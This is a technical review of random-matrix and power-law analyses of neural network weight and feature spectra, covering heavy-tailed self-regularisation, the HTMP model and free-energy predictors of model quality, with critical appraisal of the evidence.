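| Rank-collapse | Many eigenvalues at zero | Needs an extreme penalty on the weights |

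Test accuracy rose as the batch size fell. Because the experiment varied batch size directly, it shows that batch size affects the spectrum, but not that the spectrum affects accuracy, since batch size could change each separately. The phases also have no numerical boundaries, and Martin and Mahoney told them apart largely by eye. For the pretrained networks, they also chose the variance of the Marchenko–Pastur curve by eye, which makes the comparison less strict than a test with the measured variance.

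### Exponents and model quality

Martin and Mahoney then used the procedure of Clauset and colleagues to fit power laws to about 100 layers of pretrained networks. More than 80% of the layers had an exponent α between 2 and 4, a pattern they called heavy-tailed self-regularisation. They proposed that training builds correlations of every size into the weights, even without an explicit penalty for complexity, and that a smaller α indicates more of these correlations.

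The theory became popular because of its claim that α predicts how good a network is without any test data. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) compared published image classifiers and found that a smaller weighted average of α was associated with better test accuracy in nearly every family of models. This average weights each layer's α using the layer's largest eigenvalue, so it combines the shape of the spectrum with its scale. *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (2020) reports that the unweighted average can separate poorly trained models from well-trained ones, but is worse at predicting trends within a series of models, for example as depth changes. Some of the reported success may therefore come from the largest eigenvalue rather than the tail exponent.

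Engineers still use the theory. *HTMuon* (2026) modifies a training algorithm to produce heavier-tailed weight spectra, on the grounds that they often accompany better models. But heavier tails can also accompany a much worse model. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) compared ordinary language models with versions that replace layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations, with a function that bounds them. In one comparison, on 118 million tokens of training text, 92.2% of the modified model's layers had α below 6, against 63.6% for the ordinary model, yet its validation loss was 27.9% worse. The digit classifiers of Mason-Williams and colleagues performed about equally well at very different values of α. Together, these results suggest that α tracks quality only among models trained in similar ways.

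### How much of the matrix stays random

Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, used the same null to find out which parts of a trained matrix still look random. One of their tests concerns the gaps between neighbouring singular values. After rescaling so that the average gap is 1, the gaps s in a large random matrix have a density close to

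p(s) = (πs/2) exp(−πs²/4),

whatever the variance of the entries. The density is zero at s = 0 because the values repel each other. In 22 layers from small and large image classifiers, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test never rejected this formula at the 5% level. They also tested the singular vectors, whose entries should be Gaussian in a random matrix. For most vectors the test found no departure, but those belonging to the largest singular values clearly failed.

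Thamm and colleagues conclude that most of the weight matrix is random and that the learned information is in the few largest singular values. The singular vectors are better evidence for this than the gaps between singular values, because many matrices with correlated entries have the same distribution of gaps as a random matrix.

A layer can pass these tests even after learning something useful. Thamm and colleagues rescaled a network's output so that the weights barely moved during training. The spectrum of the second hidden layer stayed almost exactly Marchenko–Pastur, yet the network classified 50.4% of test images correctly, compared with 55.2% after ordinary training. When they restored that layer's initial weights, accuracy fell to 42.3%, so the layer had learned something useful. Subtracting the initial weights from the final ones showed what it had learned as a small number of large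 singular values.

### Light-tailed entries, heavy-tailed eigenvalues

The easiest way to get a heavy-tailed spectrum is to fill a matrix with independent heavy-tailed numbers. If the density of an entry w falls as |w|^(−1−μ), one very large entry produces an eigenvalue of about w² in WᵀW. The chance that w² exceeds x is the chance that |w| exceeds √x, which falls as x^(−μ/2), so the density of the large eigenvalues falls as x^(−1−μ/2). The spectral exponent α is therefore 1 + μ/2, and an α of 2.25 would need μ = 2.5.

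Martin and Mahoney use these matrices as their reference. After allowing for the finite size of real layers, they place nearly all the layers they fitted at μ between 2 and 4. They list a power law as the limiting spectrum in that range, but entries with μ above 2 have finite variance, so the spectrum still converges to the Marchenko–Pastur law as the matrix grows, and the share of eigenvalues in the tail shrinks towards zero.

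Hodgkinson and colleagues report that the entries of real weight matrices are light-tailed. *SETOL* (2025), a later development of Martin and Mahoney's theory, finds that a Laplacian distribution, whose density falls exponentially on both sides of zero, almost always fits them well.

Independent Laplacian entries cannot produce the tail. In a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix whose entries have standard deviation σ, the largest of the 16.8 million entries would typically be about 12σ, but a single entry must exceed about 64σ to pull an eigenvalue out of the bulk. The tail must therefore come from how the entries are arranged.

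Very weak correlations are enough to produce an eigenvalue outside the random bulk. Suppose we take the same matrix with independent Gaussian entries and σ = 1, assign a sign to every row and column, and add 0.031 to each entry where the two signs agree and subtract 0.031 where they differ. If the row signs are random, the correlation between two entries in the same row has a magnitude of about 0.001, and the variance of the entries rises by 0.1%. A histogram of the entries would not show the change. But the shifts all lie along one direction, and together they create an eigenvalue of 6.25, while the random bulk ends at 4. Many such patterns of different strengths could produce a whole tail, which would follow a power law if their strengths were distributed in the right way.

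A few neurons with unusually large weights could also contribute to the tail of the spectrum, even if the entries are uncorrelated and the overall histogram barely changes. Comparing the spectrum with the null that fixes the sum of squares in every row and column would show how much of the tail comes from these neurons.

*SETOL* and Martin and Mahoney both acknowledge that the heavy-tailed random matrix is a stand-in. No one knows the limiting spectrum of a strongly correlated weight matrix, so the theory uses the spectrum of a matrix with independent heavy-tailed entries, and the fitted μ describes that matrix rather than the weights.

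### The Jaynes Machine

One theory does use maximum entropy to predict trained weights. Venkatasubramanian, Sanjeevrajan and colleagues (2024), in *Arbitrage equilibrium and the emergence of universal microstructure in deep neural networks*, treat the connections in a layer as competitors in a game. A connection of strength |w| has the utility

a ln|w| − b (ln|w|)² − ln n(w),

where n(w) is the number of connections with about the same strength. The first term is the benefit of a strong connection, the second its cost, and the third a penalty for being one of many. At equilibrium every connection in the layer has the same utility. Solving for n(w) gives a log-normal distribution, in which ln|w| has mean (a + 1)/2b and variance 1/2b. They call a network in this state a Jaynes Machine.

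The penalty term adds up to the entropy of the distribution, so the equilibrium is the maximum-entropy distribution with fixed averages of ln|w| and (ln|w|)². This is the standard way to derive a log-normal, and it is open to the circularity objection. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues justify the form of the cost mainly by its success in models of incomes, bird flocks and social segregation. Their equations do not include the network's training loss. The values of a and b come from fits to each layer's weights, so the prediction amounts to a fitted log-normal.

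They tested it on 814 layers from seven networks, from BlazePose, a vision model with 2.8 million parameters, to the 13-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 2. They multiplied each bar of the histogram of |w| by |w|, fitted a log-normal curve, and got average R² values between 0.93 and 0.98. They did not fit any other distribution to the weights.

A Gaussian, the obvious alternative, would also fit well on the same plots. For Gaussian weights, the standard deviation of ln|w| after this reweighting is π/√24, or about 0.64. The average fitted value is between 0.64 and 0.70 in six of the seven networks and 1.49 in the seventh, BlazePose. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues take the near-constant value in the large networks as a sign of universal structure, but nearly Gaussian weights would also explain it.

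Even if the theory is right about the weights, it has no bearing on heavy-tailed spectra, because it predicts only the histogram of the entries, not their arrangement. Independent log-normal entries with random signs have finite variance, so the spectrum of a large matrix of them follows the Marchenko–Pastur law.

### Is the tail a power law?

Martin and Mahoney fitted power laws to the same layers of the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG19 as Thamm and colleagues did. The two groups got identical exponents but disagreed about what the exponents mean.

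| Layer | Eigenvalues | α in both studies | Best fit, Martin and Mahoney | p-value of the pure power law, Thamm and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet 1 | 4,096 | 2.29 | Power law | 0.0004 |
| AlexNet 2 | 4,096 | 2.25 | Power law | 0.0004 |
| AlexNet 3 | 1,000 | 3.02 | Power law | 0.999 |
| VGG19 1 | 4,096 | 2.27 | Power law | 0.0011 |
| VGG19 2 | 4,096 | 2.19 | Power law | 0.0007 |
| VGG19 3 | 1,000 | 2.07 | Power law with cutoff | 0.059 |

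Martin and Mahoney ranked the power law against several other curves, including the exponential and the log-normal, whereas Thamm and colleagues tested whether the data could plausibly have come from a power law at all. For all four layers with 4,096 eigenvalues, the power law seems to fit better than the other curves but still describe the data poorly. Thamm and colleagues also tested two smaller networks, and over all eight spectra they could retain the pure power law in only two, which have 300 and 1,000 eigenvalues. They regard the fitted exponent as a heuristic for comparing spectra, not as a property of the tail.

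Their test does not account for the repulsion between eigenvalues, so it should reject too rarely. This makes the rejections more convincing and the acceptances less so. The two accepted spectra have p-values of 0.963 and 0.999. Independent draws from a true power law would give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the repulsion may explain why both values are so close to 1.

A power law with an exponential cutoff often fits better than a pure power law. Martin and Mahoney list 32 image-network layers, and the cutoff version fit best for 10 of them, all in VGG networks. Thamm and colleagues found that it also fit best for the third layer of VGG19. Hodgkinson and colleagues note that it can be more informative about weight spectra.

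The log-normal was never the best fit in Martin and Mahoney's comparison, but this is weak evidence against it, because above a threshold the log-normal includes the power law as a limiting case.

*Early-stopping for Transformer model training* examines the attention query, key and value matrices of three small English-to-Chinese translation models. The log-normal frequently fitted their spectra better than the power law. The paper names six matrices as examples but omits the detailed results, and it keeps the power law because earlier work had used it. It also compares the power law with the exponential, which is easier to outperform, but lists only three matrices per model, each at one point in training, where the power law fitted significantly better. These matrices have at most 400 eigenvalues each, too few to distinguish a power law from a log-normal reliably.

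The same paper shows that α varies with training time and the choice of threshold. In the largest of the three models, the α of one value matrix was 9.92 after the first pass through the training data, 2.44 after 50 passes and 3.13 after 200. With x_min chosen afresh for each fit, most exponents for this matrix in the three models were between 2 and 4, but with x_min fixed at 0.1 they were between 1.8 and 2.6.

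### The effect of matrix shape

The fitted exponent α also depends on the shape of the matrix, even without any training. The Marchenko–Pastur bulk is widest for a square matrix and narrows as the matrix becomes longer and thinner, and a narrower spectrum gives a larger α. In *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured α in randomly initialised ResNet-34 and VGG-19 image classifiers and found much higher values in some layers than in others. Widening the network raised the α of the final layer.

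The size of the effect follows from the Marchenko–Pastur law. Hu and colleagues use the Hill estimator, which applies the maximum-likelihood formula for α to the k largest eigenvalues. When k is half the eigenvalues, a large random Gaussian matrix gives α ≈ 2.1 if it is square, 3.5 if it has four times as many rows as columns, and 3.8 if it has the proportions of a 512-by-100 layer. None of these spectra has a heavy tail, so an α of 2.1 from a square layer is not evidence of training when the fit includes this much of the bulk. The appropriate baseline is the α that the same procedure gives for random matrices of the same shape.

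Hu and colleagues correct for shape by cutting every matrix into overlapping blocks with the same proportions and fitting α to the pooled eigenvalues of the blocks. The untrained layers then get nearly equal exponents. They also used α to decide how many weights to remove from each layer of the language model LLaMA-7B. With 80% of the weights removed overall, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 79.4 using the corrected exponents and 96.0 using the uncorrected ones.

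However, tests on small blocks can miss real structure. The pattern of tiny shifts described earlier creates an eigenvalue well outside the bulk of the full 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, but in a 500-by-500 block the same pattern is too weak to distinguish from noise.

### What the rejection establishes

Trained weight matrices fail the variance null, so their entries are not independent draws with equal variance. Because the histogram of the entries has light tails, the large eigenvalues must come from how the weights are arranged, probably in large part from many weak correlations. This holds whether the eigenvalue tail is a power law, a power law with a cutoff or a log-normal.

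Several processes could have produced those correlations. Martin and Mahoney suggest that small batches let training extract finer correlations from the data. Noise in the optimisation can generate heavy tails by itself, and Hodgkinson and colleagues attribute part of the pattern to structure imposed by the model's architecture. Trained weights would violate the Marchenko–Pastur law under all three explanations, so the violation does not favour any of them over the others.

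The spectrum also leaves out most of what a layer has learned. Multiplying a trained matrix by a random rotation preserves every eigenvalue of WᵀW, and therefore α, but would normally ruin the network. Weight spectra can support a proposed process only if it predicts something more specific than a heavy tail, such as how much α should change with batch size or architecture.

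## A random-matrix model that produces the heavy tail from structure

Many weak correlations between weights can give a matrix a heavy-tailed spectrum, but this does not explain why training would produce those correlations. Hodgkinson and colleagues propose a possible explanation that works even when the matrix entries are light-tailed. In their model, the tail depends on how freely the eigenvectors can point in different directions. The model describes training in a way that closely resembles maximum entropy, so its assumptions are easy to compare with those of a null model.

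### Training as a maximum-entropy problem

Two training runs with different random seeds end at different parameters. Hodgkinson and colleagues therefore describe training by a probability distribution q over the parameters θ. It starts as π, the distribution from which the initial parameters come, and training moves it to the minimum of

⟨L⟩ + τ D(q‖π),

where ⟨L⟩ is the average training loss under q, D is the KL divergence, and τ is a positive number called the temperature. At a high temperature q stays near π. As τ falls to zero, q concentrates on the parameters with the lowest loss. The minimum is

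q(θ) ∝ π(θ) exp(−L(θ)/τ).

This is the general maximum-entropy formula, with π as the reference measure and the loss as the only constrained function. Maximising the entropy relative to π, −D(q‖π), with the average loss fixed at ℓ gives the Lagrangian −D(q‖π) − λ(⟨L⟩ − ℓ). Maximising this is the same as minimising ⟨L⟩ + D(q‖π)/λ, so τ = 1/λ. On this reading, training changes the initial distribution as little as possible while reaching a given average loss.

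The maximum-entropy interpretation is an inference from the algebra. Hodgkinson and colleagues adopt the formula because the exact path of training is too complex to analyse. They justify it by its links to stochastic optimisers and because minimising it also minimises an upper bound on test error. Neither argument shows that real training ends at this distribution.

They then split the network into its last layer of weights W and its features Φ, the activations that feed the last layer. Each part has its own temperature, τ for the weights and η for the features. For given features, the lowest value that the weights can reach is −τ ln Z(Φ), where Z(Φ) is the average of exp(−L/τ) over the initial weights. Statisticians call Z the marginal likelihood. Using −τ ln Z as the loss for the features gives

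q(Φ) ∝ Z(Φ)^(τ/η) π(Φ).

If the two temperatures are equal, a single maximum-entropy problem for W and Φ together would give the same result. If they differ, one maximum-entropy problem is nested inside another.

### The density of a trained feature matrix

Let Φ have one row for each of n training examples, and let Y hold the correct values of the network's m outputs. Take squared error, L = ‖ΦW − Y‖², and independent Gaussian initial weights with variance σ². Then exp(−L/τ) is proportional to a Gaussian density for Y with mean ΦW and variance τ/2. Averaging over W makes the columns of Y independent Gaussian vectors with covariance σ²M, where M = ΦΦᵀ + (τ/2σ²)I. With Σ = YYᵀ, the Gaussian formula gives

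Z ∝ (det M)^(−m/2) exp(−tr(ΣM⁻¹) / 2σ²).

Raising this to the power ρ = τ/η and multiplying by the initial density gives

q(M) ∝ (det M)^(−a) exp(−β tr(ΣM⁻¹)) π(M), with a = ρm/2 and β = ρ/2σ².

Hodgkinson and colleagues write the power a as α, but this α is not the tail exponent. They also give β as ρσ²/2, which does not follow from the substitution, but the difference affects only the scale of the eigenvalues.

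They obtain the same type of density, called inverse-Wishart, for the neural tangent kernel (NTK). This matrix measures how similarly a small parameter change would affect the network's outputs on each pair of training examples.

The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so ln det M is the sum of their logarithms. The density is therefore a maximum-entropy distribution with a logarithmic constraint. Here the constraint comes from averaging over the last layer's weights, which partly answers the circularity objection. A full answer would also need the value of a, which depends on the number of outputs and the two temperatures. Hodgkinson and colleagues do not measure the temperatures of a real network.

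### Eigenvalue repulsion and κ

If Σ is the identity matrix, the determinant and the trace depend only on the eigenvalues x_1, …, x_N of M, so the eigenvectors matter only through the initial density π.

The density for the Gaussian null contains a repulsion factor |x_i − x_j| for every pair of eigenvalues. Each factor arises because eigenvectors i and j are free to rotate together in the plane they span, and a small rotation changes the matrix in proportion to |x_i − x_j|. A pair that cannot rotate this way contributes no factor, so restricting the eigenvectors weakens the repulsion.

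The exact factors are awkward for most kinds of structure, so Hodgkinson and colleagues replace them with a weaker repulsion between all pairs:

q(x_1, …, x_N) ∝ Π_i x_i^(−a) exp(−β/x_i) · Π_{i<j} |x_i − x_j|^(κ/N).

The structure parameter κ is N for a symmetric matrix with no restrictions and 0 for one whose eigenvectors are all fixed. For structures in between, κ is the value that minimises the KL divergence from the approximate density to the exact one. If the exact density contains θ separate pair factors, then κ = 2θ/(N − 1), which spreads those factors evenly over all pairs.

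### From κ to a power law

Suppose one eigenvalue x is far larger than the rest. Each of its N − 1 repulsion factors is then about x^(κ/N), and their product is about x^κ. Multiplying by x^(−a) gives a density that falls as x^(−(a − κ)), so the tail exponent is α = a − κ.

Hodgkinson and colleagues express the result through γ = (κ/2) / (a − κ/2 − 1), which they keep between 0 and 1. The density of large eigenvalues is then proportional to x raised to the power

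−κ/(2γ) − 1 + κ/2.

With γ = 0.5 and κ = 10, the power is −10 − 1 + 5 = −6. With κ = 2, it is −2 − 1 + 1 = −2, so the mean eigenvalue is infinite. At finite κ, the rescaled eigenvalues of M⁻¹ follow the high-temperature Marchenko–Pastur (HTMP) distribution. As κ grows without limit at fixed γ, their distribution becomes the Marchenko–Pastur law and the power-law tail disappears. As κ approaches 0, the power for M approaches −1.

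Whether this effect makes the tail heavier or lighter depends on what stays fixed. In the example, γ is held at 0.5, so a falls from 16 to 4 as κ falls from 10 to 2. If a stayed at 16, the power would go from −6 to −14, a much lighter tail. Repulsion pushes the largest eigenvalues outwards, so removing it pulls them in. Restricting the eigenvectors makes the tail heavier only if a also falls, but in the derivation above a equals ρm/2, which does not depend on the eigenvectors. Holding γ fixed is therefore a substantial, separate assumption.

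### How much structure a heavy tail needs

The NTK of a network with m outputs and n training examples is an n × n grid of m × m blocks. Hodgkinson and colleagues calculated κ for five kinds of structure in such a matrix. The table shows κ from their formulas for 10 outputs and 100 examples (N = 1,000), and the tail exponent when γ = 0.5.

| Structure of the matrix | Formula for κ | κ for m = 10, n = 100 | α at γ = 0.5 |
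|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 0 | 0 | 1 (limit) |
| Blocks on the diagonal that share eigenvectors | m/n − 1/(2n) | 0.095 | 1.05 |
| Unrelated symmetric blocks on the diagonal | (m − 1) · mn/(mn − 1) | 9.01 | 5.50 |
| Kronecker-like | n/m + m/n | 10.1 | 6.05 |
| Any symmetric matrix | mn | 1,000 | 501 |

In a Kronecker-like matrix, every eigenvector combines one pattern across the examples with one pattern across the outputs. Earlier researchers proposed this structure for activation and NTK matrices. The formulas for the Kronecker-like structure and for the blocks that share eigenvectors are approximate fits to simulations.

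A noticeable power law requires severe restrictions on how the eigenvectors can vary. If only d of the N eigenvectors can vary, κ = d(d − 1)/(N − 1). For N = 1,000, a κ of about 10 means that 100 eigenvectors vary and 900 stay fixed. For N = 1,000,000, the same κ means that only about 0.3% of them vary.

The repulsion formula also approximates some structures better than others. With unrelated 10 × 10 blocks, a very large eigenvalue repels the nine others in its block, and κ = 9.01 reproduces this almost exactly. In the exact formula for the Kronecker-like matrix, each factor combines many differences between eigenvalues, so one very large eigenvalue affects 108 factors, but the approximation gives it the effect of about ten. The far tail in the Kronecker-like row of the table may therefore be wrong, even though κ gives the smallest KL divergence.

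### Weight matrices have a truncated tail

The power law applies to feature matrices. For weights, Hodgkinson and colleagues assume that the last layer fits the training data exactly with the smallest possible weights. Then WᵀW = Yᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹Y, so large eigenvalues of the weight matrix correspond to small eigenvalues of the feature matrix. The factor exp(−β/x), which keeps feature eigenvalues away from zero, becomes an exponential cutoff on the largest weight eigenvalues. With the mean eigenvalue scaled to 1, their density falls as

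x^(κ/(2γ) + κ/2 − 1) exp(−κx/(2γ)).

They trained MiniAlexNet at six batch sizes and plotted the model's curves over the spectrum of one layer, for which γ = 0.3255. At batch sizes of 1,000, 800 and 250, the Marchenko–Pastur curve matched the bulk of the spectrum, apart from some large separate eigenvalues. They used κ = 5.5 at a batch size of 100, κ = 1.9 at 50, and κ = 0.001 at 5, where the matrix had lost much of its rank. The curves look close to the spectra, but they report no likelihoods or comparisons with other distributions.

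Hodgkinson and colleagues call this tail a truncated power law, but it differs from the curves that other researchers fit under that name. The exponent of its power-law factor is always above −1 and is often positive. For κ = 1.9 the tail is roughly x^2.9 exp(−2.9x), far from the x^−α decay, with α between 2 and 4, that Martin and Mahoney found in most trained layers. The model can approximate such a decay only over a limited range. With γ = 0.5 and κ = 0.1, for example, the slope on log-log axes is −2 at 11.5 times the mean eigenvalue and −4 at 31.5 times. Under this model, the fitted α should therefore keep rising as an analyst raises the threshold x_min, whereas under a pure power law it would stay constant.

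### A free energy that predicts model quality

Wilson and colleagues, who include all three authors of the HTMP model, used the same description of training to study why weight spectra predict how good a network is. They call −ln Z the Bayes free energy. A lower value means that the features make the training labels more probable. If the last layer fits the labels exactly, the free energy depends on the features only through the last layer's weights. After they remove terms that are the same for all models trained on one dataset, it becomes

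F = (λ/2m) tr(WᵀW) − (1/2m) ln det(WᵀW) + ½ ln(2π/λ),

where λ, the regulariser, sets how strongly large weights count against the model. Computing F requires no data. The value of λ that minimises it is m/tr(WᵀW), and then

F = ½(1 + ln 2π) + ½ ln(A/G),

where A is the arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues of WᵀW and G is their geometric mean.

They compared F with accuracy in three groups of pretrained models. They used this best λ for the image classifiers, and the language models needed a version of F for wide output layers. The rank correlation between F and ImageNet accuracy was −0.71 for image classifiers from the torchvision library. For six Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.66 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. For six Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 397 billion parameters, it was −0.77 on the question-answering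 test MMLU-Pro.

The language-model results are weak evidence. With six models, chance alone produces rank correlations at least this strong about 17% and 10% of the time. Larger models in a family also tend to be more accurate, so anything that changes steadily with size would show a similar correlation with accuracy. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that the version of F for wide output layers is not strictly comparable between models of different widths.

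The result for image classifiers leaves out vision transformers and models that apply dropout just before the last layer (dropout randomly switches off units during training). The overall correlation was 0.14 among vision transformers and 0.00 among the models with dropout. Wilson and colleagues suggest that dropout prevents complex correlations from forming in the last layer, and that splitting a vision transformer into features and a last layer may be too crude.

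### Heaviness and scale

Wilson and colleagues next applied the HTMP distribution, with β as a separate scale parameter, and defined the heaviness of a spectrum as h = κ/β. They proved that if κ is fixed and the smallest eigenvalue is close to zero, F has a single minimum at

h* = 2γ/λ.

They then followed networks through training. In image classifiers, κ stayed roughly constant while h fell, and test error was lowest when h crossed its optimum. Pythia models reached the optimum early, and then κ rose as their errors fell. The correlation between free energy and test error during training was between 0.93 and 0.99 in the two image classifiers and two Pythia models that they highlight.

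The mean eigenvalue in this family is h/(2γ), so at a given aspect ratio h measures the overall size of the weights and not, despite its name, the shape of the tail. The condition h = h* means only that the mean eigenvalue equals 1/λ. Wilson and colleagues set λ to the inverse of the mean eigenvalue at the epoch (pass through the training data) with the lowest test error. The optimum therefore falls at that epoch by construction, and this choice of λ probably also explains much of the high correlation for image classifiers.

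They acknowledge that they tuned λ after the fact. When they recalculated it at every epoch, which removes the effect of scale, the correlation for image classifiers became very poor. For language models, either choice worked, so the shape of the spectrum seems to carry some information there.

The same theory gives a surprising answer about which shape is best. In this family, the variance of the eigenvalues divided by their squared mean is

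γ(1 + 2/κ).

Raising κ while keeping the mean fixed therefore narrows the spectrum, and Wilson and colleagues prove that it also lowers F. F is lowest at the Marchenko–Pastur limit, so the theory favours lighter tails once the scale is fixed. Their explanation is that random weights cannot fit a complex training set, so among weights that do fit, the best are those closest to Marchenko–Pastur. On this account, heavy tails result from fitting the data and do not themselves improve performance.

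Hodgkinson and colleagues noted that their model agrees with earlier conjectures that heavier tails, and hence a smaller κ, accompany better generalisation, but they warned that it was too early to link κ to generalisation precisely. The finding that κ rises as language models improve supports their caution.

The variance formula also shows why κ is not enough to describe a spectrum. An untrained square matrix has the same relative variance as a matrix with γ = 0.25 and κ = 2/3. This is another form of the problem Hu and colleagues found, in which a matrix's proportions change how heavy its tail appears.

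### Does the tail add anything to two summary statistics?

For a fixed number of eigenvalues, F depends on the spectrum only through the trace and the log-determinant. For example, the spectra (1, 6, 6) and (2, 2, 9) both have sum 13 and product 36, so they have the same F for every λ, even though the largest eigenvalue is 50% larger in the second. The log-determinant is also sensitive to the smallest eigenvalues, which a power-law fit to the tail excludes.

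The tail exponent could still predict something that these two statistics miss. *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (Martin and Mahoney, 2021) distinguishes measures of shape, such as α, from measures of scale, such as weight norms. Multiplying every weight by the same number changes the norms but not α. Wilson and colleagues compared both kinds of measure with the free energy F. The table gives their rank correlations with ImageNet accuracy. If lower free energy, smaller weights and heavier tails all accompany better models, every correlation should be negative.

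| Models | Free energy F | Trace | Largest eigenvalue | Fitted α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older ResNet, VGG and DenseNet weights | 0.48 | −0.88 | −0.89 | 0.54 |
| Current models without dropout or vision transformers | −0.71 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Current models with dropout | 0.00 | −0.42 | −0.66 | −0.08 |
| Vision transformers | 0.14 | 0.17 | −0.31 | 0.77 |

The fitted α correlates with accuracy in the wrong direction in three of the four groups and barely correlates with it in the fourth. The two measures of scale predicted accuracy well for the older weights but not for the current ones. This fits an observation in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* that the weighted version of α often behaves like an improved average of log norms.

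None of these results shows that tail shape improves on the trace and log-determinant, but Wilson and colleagues did not test this directly. A direct test could check whether α predicts accuracy among models with similar traces and log-determinants. It would also have to compare models within families, because pooling families can reverse a correlation. In the older group, F correlates with accuracy at −0.90 among ResNets and −0.80 among DenseNets, but at 0.81 among VGG networks, which use dropout.

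### Structure as a cause of the tail

The HTMP model does not fully explain trained networks, because κ describes the density π from before training. In the MiniAlexNet experiment, κ fell from infinity to 1.9 as the batch size shrank, although the architecture and initialisation stayed the same. Training must therefore have changed the structure, and the model has no equation for that change. The network may have learned the restriction on the eigenvectors, in which case the model explains the tail using a restriction that still needs explaining.

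Feature matrices can have heavy-tailed spectra even before training. Hodgkinson and colleagues calculated neural tangent kernel (NTK) spectra for three image classifiers on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images (small photographs in ten classes). At initialisation, the spectra already had power-law tails with exponents below 2, while the weight matrices still followed the Marchenko–Pastur law. Training to 100% accuracy on those images changed the upper tail little. We therefore don't need a model of trained features to explain this heavy tail, which could come from the architecture or the images.

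Those exponents also allow a rough check on the theory. With 1,000 examples and 10 outputs, a Kronecker-like NTK has κ ≈ 100, and at γ = 0.5 its tail exponent would be 51. An exponent below 2 would require γ above 0.98. If the NTK really has this structure, either γ is very close to 1 or most of the tail comes from correlations in the data.

Wilson and colleagues also trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with randomly shuffled labels, so the images held no information about the labels. The network memorised the labels, and the HTMP distribution still fitted its weight spectrum closely. A good HTMP fit is therefore not evidence that a network has learned anything useful about its task.

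Every published value of κ for a real network was fitted to the spectrum that the model is supposed to explain. Wilson and colleagues chose κ to minimise the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. For some matrices they first removed the five largest and five smallest eigenvalues because these made fitting harder, which also removed the end of the tail. A stronger test would predict κ from the architecture before looking at any spectrum. For a Kronecker-like NTK with 1,000 examples, moving from 10 outputs to 100 should lower κ from about 100 to about 10 and, at a fixed γ, make the tail much heavier.

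## Activation spectra and feature frequencies: how much comes from the data

In the random-matrix model, heavy tails come from structure in the network, but they could also come from the data. Word counts follow Zipf's law, and the covariance matrices of many image and text datasets have power-law spectra. A network that only passed on these patterns would contain power laws without having learned anything that produces them.

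### Power law in, power law out

Hodgkinson and colleagues call this principle "power law in, power law out". Multiplying single numbers shows why it works. Suppose X exceeds z with probability 1/z² for z ≥ 1, so its density has α = 3. Multiply X by an independent number Y that is 0.5 or 2 with equal probability. For z ≥ 2,

P(XY > z) = ½ (0.5/z)² + ½ (2/z)² = 2.125/z².

The multiplication changes the constant but not the exponent. The same holds for any positive Y with a light enough tail. If Y has the heavier tail, the product has Y's exponent. An independent factor can therefore make a tail heavier but not lighter.

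For matrices, let Σ be the covariance of the data and M₀ the feature matrix that the network would have if the data were uncorrelated. The result applies to feature matrices of the form

M = Σ^(1/2) M₀ Σ^(1/2).

Suppose the share of Σ's eigenvalues above z falls as z^(−a), apart from slowly varying factors such as logarithms. Suppose also that the eigenvalues of M₀, raised to the power a + 1, have a finite average. Then the share of M's eigenvalues above z also falls as z^(−a), so Σ and M have the same tail exponent, α = a + 1.

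In the simplest case, all the eigenvalues of M₀ lie between two positive limits, a and b. By a standard inequality, the k-th largest eigenvalue of M then lies between a times and b times the k-th largest eigenvalue of Σ. With the Marchenko–Pastur limits, a = 0.25 and b = 2.25, the rank plot of M stays between two parallel copies of the rank plot of Σ.

This argument depends only on the covariance of the data, so Gaussian noise with the same covariance as a set of photographs would give M the same tail exponent as the photographs.

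### Do exponents differ between architectures?

Hodgkinson and colleagues reject the idea that the data alone produce the power law, because every architecture trained on the same data would then have the same exponent. They cite two earlier studies of weight matrices in pretrained networks as evidence.

This evidence is indirect, because the prediction concerns feature matrices. Hu and colleagues showed that the exponents of weight matrices also depend on the matrices' shape, even before training, so architectures with different layer shapes would have different exponents anyway. Architectures can also receive different inputs from the same images, because a convolutional layer takes small patches as input, and their covariance differs from that of whole images.

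Small differences between fitted exponents would not refute inheritance either, because the result describes the far end of the tail. With limits of 0.25 and 2.25, the slope of the rank plot between ranks 1 and 1,000 could change by up to 0.32. If the data had α = 2, a fit over that range could give an exponent anywhere from 1.76 to 2.47.

Experiments that change one thing at a time are more informative. Changing only the batch size changed the weight spectra of MiniAlexNet, so the data cannot be the only source of the tail in weights. For activations, *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* found that the rank exponent falls during training, even though the data source stays the same. However, the power-law tails in the neural tangent kernels of untrained image classifiers are compatible with inheritance from the data, though they do not prove it.

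In Hodgkinson and colleagues' model of training, the covariance Σ is YYᵀ, which comes from the labels, not the inputs. If each row of Y has a 1 for the correct answer and 0 elsewhere, a classifier with ten equally common classes gives YYᵀ ten equal non-zero eigenvalues, so it has no heavy tail. A power law in the images would have to enter through M₀, which they assume is light-tailed in deriving their result.

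For a language model, the correct answer is the next token, so the non-zero eigenvalues of YYᵀ are the numbers of times each token occurs, which roughly follow Zipf's law. A power law in the model's features could therefore come directly from the text. This is only suggestive, because the derivation assumes squared error and language models train with a different loss.

### How often SAE features fire

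Zipf's law in text is also the obvious candidate for explaining how often SAE features fire. Peter and Søgaard found firing frequencies close to Zipf's law in Gemma-2-2b. For the same three SAEs, they also fitted rank plots of the features' mean squared activations and of the eigenvalues of the decoder's covariance. The decoder holds one direction per feature and rebuilds the activations from these directions.

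| Quantity | Rank exponent | α | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing frequency | 1.00–1.20 | 1.83–2.00 | 0.868–0.887 |
| Mean squared activation | 1.03–1.27 | 1.79–1.97 | 0.741–0.857 |
| Eigenvalues of the decoder's covariance | 0.54–0.72 | 2.39–2.85 | 0.916–0.922 |

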